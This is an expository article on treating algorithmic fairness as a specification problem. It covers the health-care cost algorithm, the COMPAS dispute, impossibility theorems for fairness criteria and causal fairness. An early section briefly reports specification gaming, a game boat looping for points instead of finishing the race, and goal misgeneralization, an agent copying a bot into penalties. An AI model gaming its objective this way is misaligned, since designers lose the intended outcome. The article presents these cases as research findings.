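# Fairness as a specification problem in machine learning safety

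## What does it mean to call fairness a specification problem?

Fairness research in machine learning studies whether systems that learn from data treat people unjustly because of characteristics such as race or sex, and how to prevent this. Safety research studies what causes unintended behaviour in these systems and how to correct it. In 2019 the organisers of a workshop on safe machine learning classified fairness as a safety topic under the heading of specification. A specification states what a system should do. It includes the objective the system optimises, the labels (recorded outcomes) it learns from and any constraints on its behaviour. On this view, when a system treats a group unfairly, the fault often lies in what its designers specified, so following the specification more accurately may not make the system fairer.

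### Specification, robustness and assurance

Calling fairness a specification problem places it in one of three areas of AI safety research that Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini set out in September 2018, in the first post on the safety research blog of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, announced the post and quoted its claim that the three areas cover "a sufficiently wide spectrum to provide a useful categorisation" of research. Specification means defining the purpose of the system. Robustness means designing it to withstand perturbations, such as unfamiliar conditions or inputs that an attacker has altered. Assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling what the system does. A hiring tool that ranks applicants by the wrong quality has a specification fault. If it ranks well in the office whose records it learned from but badly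 everywhere else, it lacks robustness. If nobody can find out why it ranks applicants as it does, it lacks assurance.

A system's objective can also be divided into three versions, which *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) explains with the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is everything the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug to its new place within a certain time without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that penalises slowness and encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects. The revealed specification is the behaviour people observe once the robot is at work. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) credits the distinction to Ortega and his co-authors and describes the three versions as wishes, blueprint and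 behaviour.

The objective that designers specify can fail to capture what they want. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Rudner and Toner recount a well-known case in which a boat in a racing video game earned the most points by looping endlessly in a harbour instead of finishing the race. A system can also learn the wrong behaviour when the objective is correct. Shah and colleagues discuss an agent whose designers correctly rewarded it for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. It trained beside an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated penalties.

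Shah and colleagues classify the sphere-visiting failure as a robustness problem. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) likewise uses "misspecification" only for the gap between what the designer intended and what the designer implemented, though it defines specification broadly enough to include the training environment and the training algorithm. Fairness is mainly a problem of misspecification in this sense.

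*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still uses the category. Its research area subtitled "Defining the system's purpose" pairs specification with validation, the check that a specification meets the needs of the user, the developer or society. Including society matters for fairness because the people a lending or sentencing model assesses are usually neither its users nor its developers.

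### Fairness in the 2019 workshop and tutorial

The workshop took place in New Orleans on 6 May 2019, at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The call for papers, ICLR's *SafeML2019* (2019), lists eight organisers, four of them from DeepMind. Silvia Chiappa, a DeepMind researcher who has also worked on causal definitions of fairness, is listed first. On ICLR's page for the event, *Safe Machine Learning*, the organisers credited the three-part division to Ortega and colleagues and said that one aim was to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety.

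The call lists three topics under specification: reward hacking, side effects and fairness. Reward hacking occurs when a system exploits a difference between the reward its designers wrote down and the one they meant. Side effects are needless disruptions an agent causes while pursuing its goal. For fairness, the organisers pointed to the use of machine learning in health care, hiring, lending and criminal risk assessment. They asked how to keep systems from reflecting sampling bias, data collection problems and the "historical prejudices, cultural stereotypes, and existing demographic inequalities contained in the data".

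*ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) reports that only 2 of the 35 accepted papers were on fairness. Another 5 were on long-term safety and value alignment, and 14 were on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. The remaining 14 covered interpretability (5), safe reinforcement learning (3), other robustness topics (3), verification (2) and privacy (1). Krakovna, one of the organisers, attributed the imbalance to the submissions, since half of those on near-term safety were about adversarial examples. Neither of the two talks in the specification area was on fairness. The grouping was therefore the organisers' proposal for how the subjects should fit together, and the programme gives little sign that fairness researchers had already adopted it.

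Later that year Chiappa and Jan Leike, also of DeepMind, argued for the grouping in different terms in *Safe Machine Learning*, a tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). According to its abstract, specification research deals with undesired behaviour that comes from objectives that are "only surrogates of desired ones". A surrogate objective is a measurable target that a system optimises in place of what its designers want. The abstract's two examples are training on a data set that contains historical biases and trying to measure the progress of reinforcement learning agents (systems that learn by trial and reward) in a real-world setting. The tutorial then concentrated on fairness and on the alignment of such agents, which means making them pursue what their designers, their users or society intend.

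The workshop call treats unfairness as something in the data that designers must keep out of the system. The tutorial treats it as a result of choosing a stand-in for the real goal. Many cases fit both descriptions. Amazon developed a tool that rated job applicants' CVs from one to five stars, and trained it on the CVs of people it had hired before. The tool gave lower ratings to CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". One can call this prejudice in the data. Rudner and Toner call it misspecification: the company wanted high ratings for strong candidates, and the tool's actual target was resemblance to past hires. (They add that it is unclear how far Amazon used the tool in practice.)

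The two descriptions suggest different repairs. Someone who thinks of bias as a contaminant will look for errors in the records, gaps in the sample, or a column for sex that should be removed. Thinking in terms of surrogates means first asking what quantity the model predicts and how far it differs from the quantity that matters, a question that still makes sense when every record is correct. Alignment researchers ask the same question about reward functions. However, the surrogate framing assumes that the designers have a desired objective, and people often disagree about what that objective is when it comes to fairness.

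### The algorithm that predicted cost

A case from American health care shows how much the choice of surrogate can matter. In October 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, reported on a commercial product that hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools cover roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had access to the system's inputs, outputs and objective, as well as the patients' later health, which is rare for a proprietary system. Their data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, between 2013 and 2015.

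The case also illustrates the field's basic terms. The sensitive attribute, A, is the characteristic on which people fear unfair treatment, here race. The label, Y, is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. The developer of this algorithm had chosen each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The prediction, Ŷ, is the model's output, here a risk score computed from the age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medication and detailed costs in the previous year's insurance claims. The algorithm did not use race as an input. For yes-or-no labels, the base rate is the share of a group whose label is positive. If the label were high blood pressure, the base rate in this sample would be 44% for Black patients and 29% for White patients.

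At the hospital, a score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for enrolment, and a score above the 55th sent the case to the patient's doctor for consideration. Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with equal scores and found that, at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. They then simulated replacing healthier White patients above that threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically marked group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

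Yet the score was close to unbiased as a forecast of spending. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and the figures were also close among the highest scores. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to barriers that poorer patients face in reaching care, such as transport and competing demands from work, and to the ways race affects dealings with doctors, including distrust of the health system. They conclude that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health", so a better model of the same label would not have helped.

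To test this, the team trained three new models in the same way, again without race as an input, and varied only the label.

| Label | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
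| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so a hospital that cares about both must decide how to weigh them. None of the models comes near 46.5%, but that figure came from swapping patients according to their actual health, which isn't available when a model makes its predictions.

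The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in that data set had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### Label, loss function and fairness criterion

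The health-care algorithm's fault was in its label. Medical researchers now describe this kind of fault in nearly the same words that safety researchers use for misspecification. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* defines label bias as the use of a biased proxy "in place of the ideal prediction target" and gives this algorithm as its example. Finding such a fault does not always take a large study. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for comparing candidate labels, which its developers tried on the same choice between cost and health with a sample of 1,024 patients.

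A replacement label can be a surrogate too. A count of chronic conditions depends on recorded diagnoses, which *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns can reflect clinicians' judgement and local resources as well as disease. Obermeyer and colleagues partly addressed this problem by also checking laboratory results and vital signs. At equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia. If doctors underdiagnose people who see them less, the count of conditions probably understates the disparity.

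A specification can also fail at the loss function, the formula that scores each prediction against its label during training. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey, Chiappa and colleagues, 2022) gives an invented example in which the labels are distributed almost evenly between men and women. A model predicts from an applicant's degree whether the applicant will pass a hiring test. Of the men, 80% have degrees in maths and 20% in statistics; for the women, the proportions are reversed. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%. The men's pass rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.506 and the women's is 0.494, a gap of 0.012.

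Suppose the designers train the model with squared error, which penalises a prediction by the square of its distance from the outcome. The model does best by giving mathematicians 0.51 and statisticians 0.49, and the gap between the average predictions for men and women stays at 0.012. If the designers instead use zero-one loss, which counts each prediction only as right or wrong, the model does best by passing every mathematician and failing every statistician. It then passes 80% of the men and 20% of the women, a gap of 0.6. Ashurst and colleagues call this introduced unfairness, meaning a disparity between groups that is larger in a model's predictions than in its training labels. Cleaning the data would not remove it. The hospital algorithm shows no sign of this fault, since it gave graded scores and its cost forecasts matched real costs about equally well for both groups.

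The remaining place is the fairness criterion, the rule by which designers or auditors decide whether a system's treatment of groups is acceptable. Demographic parity is the criterion that each group should receive positive predictions at the same rate. Black patients made up 11.9% of the hospital's sample and 17.7% of those above the enrolment line, which works out at about 1.6 times the White rate. By that criterion the algorithm favoured Black patients, and an engineer who enforced it would have taken places away from the sicker group. Calibration by group requires instead that people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their group:

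E[Y | Ŷ, A = Black] = E[Y | Ŷ, A = White]

With spending as Y, the algorithm roughly satisfied this equation. With health in place of spending, it failed badly.

Obermeyer and colleagues knew that a system cannot in general satisfy all fairness criteria at once, so they had to choose. They chose calibration for health because the algorithm's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs. If they had tested calibration only against the developer's label, they would have found almost nothing wrong.

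## Which fairness criterion should a system meet, and can it meet several at once?

A system's purpose often settles the choice of fairness criterion less clearly than it did for the hospital algorithm. Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria, most of them versions of demographic parity, equal error rates or predictive parity. When base rates differ between groups, a useful but imperfect system cannot fully meet any two of these three, so somebody has to choose which one to put in the specification.

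### Three criteria and the complaints behind them

For two groups, a and b, demographic parity means that:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Demographic parity addresses the complaint that a group gets too few of the jobs, loans or college places. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes it as well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. Its formula does not include the label Y, which appeals to people who distrust the labels. But this omission also means that a system with perfect predictions would fail the test whenever base rates differed between groups. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) reports that many writers reject demographic parity for this reason.

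Equal error rates means that the false positive rate and the false negative rate are each the same in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = b)

The complaint here comes from people who are predicted to behave badly but do not. If harmless members of one group get higher risk scores than harmless members of another, they "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores" (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*).

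Predictive parity applies the idea of calibration by group to yes-or-no labels, so that a prediction ŷ carries the same chance of a positive label in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = b)

If a system doesn't meet this criterion, a "high risk" rating is weaker evidence about members of one group than about members of the other, and an official who knows this has a reason to treat people with the same rating differently. Many authors, including Chouldechova, apply the criterion only to positive predictions. They compare positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive predictions that are correct, across groups.

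The principle of treating like cases alike does not help us choose between the last two criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that "like cases" could mean people who will behave the same way or people with the same score.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool from Northpointe, later renamed Equivant, that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Courts in many parts of the United States have used the scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. The questionnaire behind the scores covers topics such as prior arrests, employment and housing, but not race.

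In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused the COMPAS tool of bias against black defendants. Its reporters obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them to criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and any score above 4 (medium or high risk) as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for the 6,150 black and white defendants with two years of follow-up.

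| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

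ProPublica's case rested on the error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score, and among those who did, white defendants were far more likely to have a low one. Northpointe replied that the scores had predictive parity, and the last row of the table roughly bears this out. (Published base rates vary slightly. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, give 52% and 39%.)

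Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off of 4 was too low and proposed 7, but Chouldechova found a large imbalance in error rates at 7 too. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later identified a more serious problem, a mistake in building the data set that had inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also distorted the predictive values but had little effect on the error rates. Both sides had therefore described the tool more or less correctly but disagreed about which description mattered.

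### Why the criteria conflict

Let p be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate and TPR its true positive rate, which is 1 minus the false negative rate. Bayes' rule then gives the positive predictive value:

PPV = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

The conflict is easier to see in odds:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [p / (1 − p)] × [TPR / FPR]

The first bracket depends only on the base rate, and the second only on the error rates. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, only the first bracket differs between them, so their predictive values differ.

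Take two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%, and a model with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 2 after restoring predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with positive labels | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| True positives | 400 | 160 | 160 |
| False positives | 100 | 160 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 5% |
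| Positive predictive value | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Share receiving a positive prediction | 50% | 32% | 20% |

A positive prediction is right 80% of the time in group 1 and 50% of the time in group 2. To bring group 2 up to 80% at the same true positive rate, the designers must cut its false positives from 160 to 40, which lowers its false positive rate to 5%. People with negative labels are then four times as likely to get a wrong prediction in group 1 as in group 2. The change also widens the gap between the groups' positive prediction rates from 18 percentage points to 30. It requires a model that is better at distinguishing positives from negatives in group 2, because raising the threshold for a positive prediction would normally lose true positives as well.

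COMPAS had similar positive predictive values for black and white defendants but different error rates. In ProPublica's counts, the odds of reoffending were 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. The ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate partly offset this difference, at 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. If the tool had made errors among black defendants at the same rates as among white defendants, the predictive values would have been 70% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

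Chouldechova proved the conflict for yes-or-no predictions by rearranging the same equation. She also worked out the effect of unequal error rates when a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty. If the rating added 12 months to a sentence, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average 12 × (0.449 − 0.235), or about 2.6 months, more than white defendants who would not reoffend. When a high score brings help instead, as it did at the hospital, the same gap can benefit the group that is more often given a high score by mistake.

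Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related theorem about three conditions on scores that serve as probabilities. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have positive labels. The average score of people with positive labels must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people with negative labels. These last two conditions, which they call balance, extend equal error rates to scores. A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

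Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove a version of this in a few lines. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. Let m₁ be the average score of people with positive labels and m₀ that of people with negative labels, each the same in both groups because of balance. Then p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀ holds for each group, and subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives:

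p_a − p_b = (p_a − p_b) × (m₁ − m₀)

If the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so everyone with a positive label must have a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to the judgements of parole boards as much as to software.

The exception for perfect prediction is slightly wider if predictive parity covers only positive predictions. A model with no false positives in either group then has a PPV of 100% in both, even if it has false negatives. If the criterion also covers negative predictions, the model must have no false negatives either.

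Demographic parity also conflicts with each of the other criteria. If two groups have equal error rates, their rates of positive prediction differ by (TPR − FPR) × (p_a − p_b), which in the example is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. When base rates differ, this gap is zero only if TPR equals FPR, in which case the predictions carry no information about the label. A model can satisfy demographic parity together with predictive parity for both positive and negative predictions only if the base rates are equal.

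### Meeting the criteria approximately

The theorems concern exact equality, which few practitioners insist on. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of error rates and predictive values that are arithmetically possible for different pairs of base rates, in steps of one percentage point. Across all pairs, they found 3,640 combinations when both groups had to match exactly and 199,314 when each measure could differ by up to 10 points. With a 5-point tolerance, many combinations remained when base rates differed by less than 20 points.

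The base rates in the COMPAS data differ by 12 points. By the equation above, a tool with a false positive rate of 28.5% and a false negative rate of 52.7% among black defendants would have a PPV of 63.8% for them. All three figures are within 5 points of those for white defendants, so the impossibility theorems do not explain all of the 21-point gap in false positive rates that ProPublica reported. However, this hypothetical tool would miss more than half of the black defendants who reoffended, whereas COMPAS missed 28%. Its low scores would also be less reliable for black defendants. Of those with low scores, 44% would reoffend, compared with 29% of white defendants with low scores, so this approximate solution works only if predictive parity is not required for low scores.

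A 5-point tolerance achieves little for the two groups in the worked example, whose base rates are 30 points apart. Lowering both of group 2's error rates by 5 points raises its PPV from 50% to 59%, still far below group 1's 80%.

Bell and colleagues also searched five real data sets for selections of people that would satisfy the constraints without lowering predictive value, and often found them. For predicting employment in New York, such selections existed at every size, whether the groups were defined by race or by sex. For predicting diabetes in a Bangladeshi sample, where the base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, they existed only if the model selected between 5% and 10% of the patients. For predicting results on a Ukrainian school test in German, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones, there were none. The searches used the true outcomes, so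 even where a suitable selection exists, it may not be possible to train a model to find it.

Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that a method can come close to meeting their three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. This is compatible with the results of Bell and colleagues, who in effect investigated how far base rates can differ and predictions can err while a method still comes close. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) instead works out which combinations of unfairness remain possible whatever adjustment a designer makes.

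Other papers change a criterion or an assumption instead of loosening the tolerance. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) weaken calibration to a condition they call Spanning, which is compatible with equal error rates in nontrivial cases. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that people behave the same way whatever the decision rule is. For instance, a lending rule may affect how many people repay, in which case the base rates are not fixed in advance. The paper proves that a rule can then achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity. This result would matter most where people know the rule and can respond to it.

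Smola and Smola also show a limit of the many fairness criteria that compare the average of some quantity between groups. If the groups' data differ at all, a model can pass every test on any finite list of such criteria while some further comparison still reveals a difference. They also prove that when base rates differ, removing all information about group membership from the inputs, both overall and among people with the same label, removes all the predictive information too. Partial removal is possible, but the resulting loss grows with the gap in base rates. These results rest on the strong assumption that any difference between the groups is potentially unfair.

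### Whether fairness requires every criterion

Hedden argues against that assumption with an example about coins. Each person receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and then enters room A or room B at random. The algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Room A has twelve people whose coins have a 0.75 chance of heads and eight whose coins have a 0.125 chance. Room B has ten people whose coins have a 0.6 chance and ten whose coins have a 0.4 chance. If the number of heads in each room matches its expected value, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

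The false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rates are 10% and 40%. Positive predictions are right 75% of the time in A and 60% in B, and 60% of the people in A receive one, compared with 50% in B. Yet the algorithm ignores the rooms and no other could be expected to predict better. Hedden concludes that none of these equalities is a necessary condition of fairness. Only calibration of the scores survives. (A calibrated score can lose predictive parity once someone turns it into a yes-or-no prediction, because "above 0.5" covers different mixtures of scores in the two rooms.)

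The example shows that a gap in error rates does not prove an algorithm unfair. Hedden acknowledges that it shows much less about COMPAS, because nobody has oppressed the people of room B and the room does not influence anyone's coin. He adds that a gap may still be evidence of unfairness. A reply, summarised by its authors for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accepts the argument for some systems but holds that it does not apply to most systems in use, for which the rejected criteria might even be necessary.

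*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reaches a similar position by considering policy. It recommends estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to everyone. If risk is distributed differently in two groups, this policy will normally produce different error rates. To equalise the rates, a court might have to detain low-risk members of one group or release high-risk members of the other, which could harm people in both. An expanded version of the paper (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar criticism of approximate criteria and argues that designers should compare the consequences of possible policies directly.

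Calibrated scores can still be used to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to minority applicants. It scores everyone by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If minority and majority applicants within each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn away creditworthy people who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates. A designer who relies on calibration therefore also has to show that the model uses the relevant information available.

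A score that is calibrated for one pair of groups may not be calibrated for another. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica found that among people rated high-risk, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more general version of this objection from Hu (2025), who argues that only a perfectly accurate algorithm is calibrated for every group to which people belong, so it is wrong to claim that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone.

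The encyclopedia also describes ways to judge when an error gap is unfair without requiring equal error rates. Babic and Johnson King (2025) treat the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group as evidence of whether a decision-maker cares equally about the groups. ProPublica counted 1.5 false positives for every false negative among black defendants and 0.76 among white defendants. That looks like caution towards black defendants and leniency towards white defendants, although applying a single threshold to groups with different risks can produce the same pattern. Lazar and Stone (2023) consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve its accuracy for that group without making the advantaged group unreasonably worse off. COMPAS might pass that test, since it ranked defendants about equally well in both groups, putting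 62.5% of pairs in the right order for white defendants and 62.3% for black defendants.

These arguments make calibration the best default for a score that officials will read as a probability, provided the label is sound. Chiappa and Isaac argue that the label was not sound for COMPAS, because arrests partly reflect where the police patrol. Error rates still matter, because they show who is harmed by mistakes. The false positive rate matters most when a positive prediction leads to detention, but when it leads to tutoring or medical care, the greater concern is the false negative rate, the share of people who needed help and did not get it. Designers can also reduce the harm without changing the predictions, for example by attaching milder consequences to a high score.

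US discrimination law, as Corbett-Davies and Goel described it in 2018, did not generally require any of these criteria. In employment and housing, it prohibited practices with an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion, because the diploma had little to do with job performance. If the diploma had been necessary for the job, the disparity would have been legal. The four-fifths rule in employment law is the closest to demographic parity. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains that the rule treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If a positive prediction in the worked example meant a job offer, group 2's rate of 32%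 would be only 64% of group 1's, despite the equal error rates. Constitutional law also limited the remedies, because courts treated government decisions based explicitly on race as suspect, and equalising error rates may require a different threshold for each race. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required equal error rates from pretrial risk tools, but it did not pass.

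## Can a causal model say which differences are unfair?

The criteria in the previous section compare predictions and outcomes between groups, regardless of why the groups differ. Causal definitions of fairness take those reasons into account. A researcher draws a diagram of how the sensitive attribute influences the other variables, and people then have to judge which of those influences are unfair. A causal model can't make that judgement for them, but it can help to measure an unfair influence and remove it.

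### Two paths to rejection at Berkeley

In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley accepted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the women. Within departments the gap vanished, and some departments accepted women at slightly higher rates than men. Women had applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, note that writers on causality have used this case repeatedly.

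A causal graph uses arrows to show which variables directly influence which others. In a simple graph of the Berkeley case, arrows run from sex (A) to choice of department (D), from D to the admission decision (Y), from qualifications (Q) to Y, and from A to Y. Sex can therefore affect admission indirectly, through choice of department (A → D → Y), or directly (A → Y). The direct path means that staff treat equally qualified applicants to the same department differently because of their sex.

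The direct path from sex to admission is plainly unfair, but people can disagree about the path through choice of department. Chiappa and Isaac describe three possibilities in *Causal Bayesian Networks* (2019). If women freely choose competitive departments, the path is fair as far as the college is concerned. If historical or cultural pressure steers their choices, the path is unfair. If the college lowers admission rates in the departments that women prefer, its response is unfair even though the choice is fair. Admission records alone may not be enough to tell which of these is true.

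The answer determines which statistical criterion is suitable.

| Does the college treat the sexes differently? | Is the path through department fair? | Suitable criterion |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Equal error rates or predictive parity |
| Yes | Yes | None of the three |
| Yes or no | No | Demographic parity |

Equal error rates and predictive parity treat the recorded decisions as correct, so a model that reproduced every past decision would satisfy both, even if staff had marked women down. Demographic parity has the opposite fault, because a college that treats all applicants alike can still violate it if women choose their departments freely.

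The same causal path can be fair in one setting and unfair in another. For example, *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) notes that a physical fitness test may be reasonable for construction workers but not for accountants. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) recommends asking policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the general public to decide which paths are unfair.

### Interventions and path-specific effects

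An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves every other mechanism in the graph as it was. Chiappa and Isaac explain the idea with exercise (A) and heart health (Y), which both depend on age (C). People who exercise more may have healthier hearts partly because they are younger. An intervention on exercise removes the arrow from age to exercise, so that only the effect of exercise remains. If age is the only common cause, researchers can estimate the result without an experiment, by comparing people of the same age and averaging over the ages in the population:

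P(Y | do(A = a)) = Σ P(Y | A = a, C = c) × P(C = c), summed over all ages c

This reasoning can also clear an employer of suspicion. Suppose a firm hires based only on education, and education influences people's religious beliefs. The firm will hire members of some religions more often than others, even though there is no causal path from religion to the hiring decision.

A path-specific effect is the part of one variable's influence on another that travels along chosen paths. To calculate it, a researcher changes the attribute along those paths only and holds it at a baseline value along the rest. With men as the baseline (A = 0), the direct effect of being a woman on admission is:

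E[Y with A = 1, and D as it would be if A were 0] − E[Y with A = 0]

An invented linear model makes this concrete:

Admission score = 50 − 5A + 2Q + 3D

D = 4 − 2A + individual variation

Here A is 1 for women, Q is the applicant's qualification and D is the openness of the chosen department. The direct effect is −5 points. The effect through department is the product of the coefficients along the path, −2 × 3 = −6 points, so the total effect is −11 points. If the path through department is fair, a gap of 6 points between equally qualified men and women is acceptable.

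Nabi and Shpitser applied path-specific effects to the COMPAS data on reoffending. For illustration, they assumed that race may fairly influence a prediction through prior convictions but not directly. In an unconstrained model, the direct effect of race made the odds of reoffending 1.3 times as high for a black defendant as for a white one. Training the model to keep this ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered its accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, whereas removing race from the outcome model lowered it to 64.0%.

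Chiappa and Isaac draw a similar graph for COMPAS but do not accept that its path through criminal history is fair. They think the uneven policing that makes the label unsound also affects the number of prior arrests. The two pairs of researchers would therefore remove different amounts of racial influence from the same data.

### Counterfactual fairness

An average effect of zero can conceal a system that harms half the population because of their race and favours the other half for the same reason. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, therefore proposed a test for individuals. A decision is counterfactually fair if it stays the same in the counterfactual world where the person's sensitive attribute is different. Formally, for a person with attribute a and other recorded characteristics x, and for any other value a′:

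P(Ŷ with A set to a | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ | X = x, A = a)

Both sides are conditional on the person's real record, which provides evidence about the background factors that distinguish that person from others. The analyst infers those factors from the record, changes the attribute, and then recalculates everything the attribute influences. A prediction passes the test automatically if it depends only on things the attribute does not influence.

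A model may need the attribute as an input to pass the test. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer in a world where aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer predicts accidents from colour alone, it will overcharge members of that race. In a linear model, adding race lets the insurer subtract the effect of race on colour and recover the part that reflects aggressive driving.

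The researchers tested their approach by predicting first-year grades in a survey of 21,790 American law students. They assumed that race and sex influence both earlier grades and entrance test scores, so no recorded input was safe to use directly. One of their models used an inferred hidden variable, which they called knowledge, and had a root mean squared error of 0.929. Another used the part of each student's earlier results that race and sex did not predict, and had an error of 0.918. By comparison, the error was 0.873 for a model with all the inputs and 0.894 for one without race and sex. The loss of accuracy was modest, but the fairness of both models depends on the assumed causal graph.

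In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022), Rosenblatt and Witter argue that causal modeling adds little. They offer a proof that any counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm satisfying demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial modification. A reply, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), rejects the equivalence in its title. The two criteria coincide in many simple cases, including the insurance example, but not for every causal graph. The firm that hires on education alone is counterfactually fair with respect to religion, since changing someone's religion would not change their education, yet it hires religious groups at different rates.

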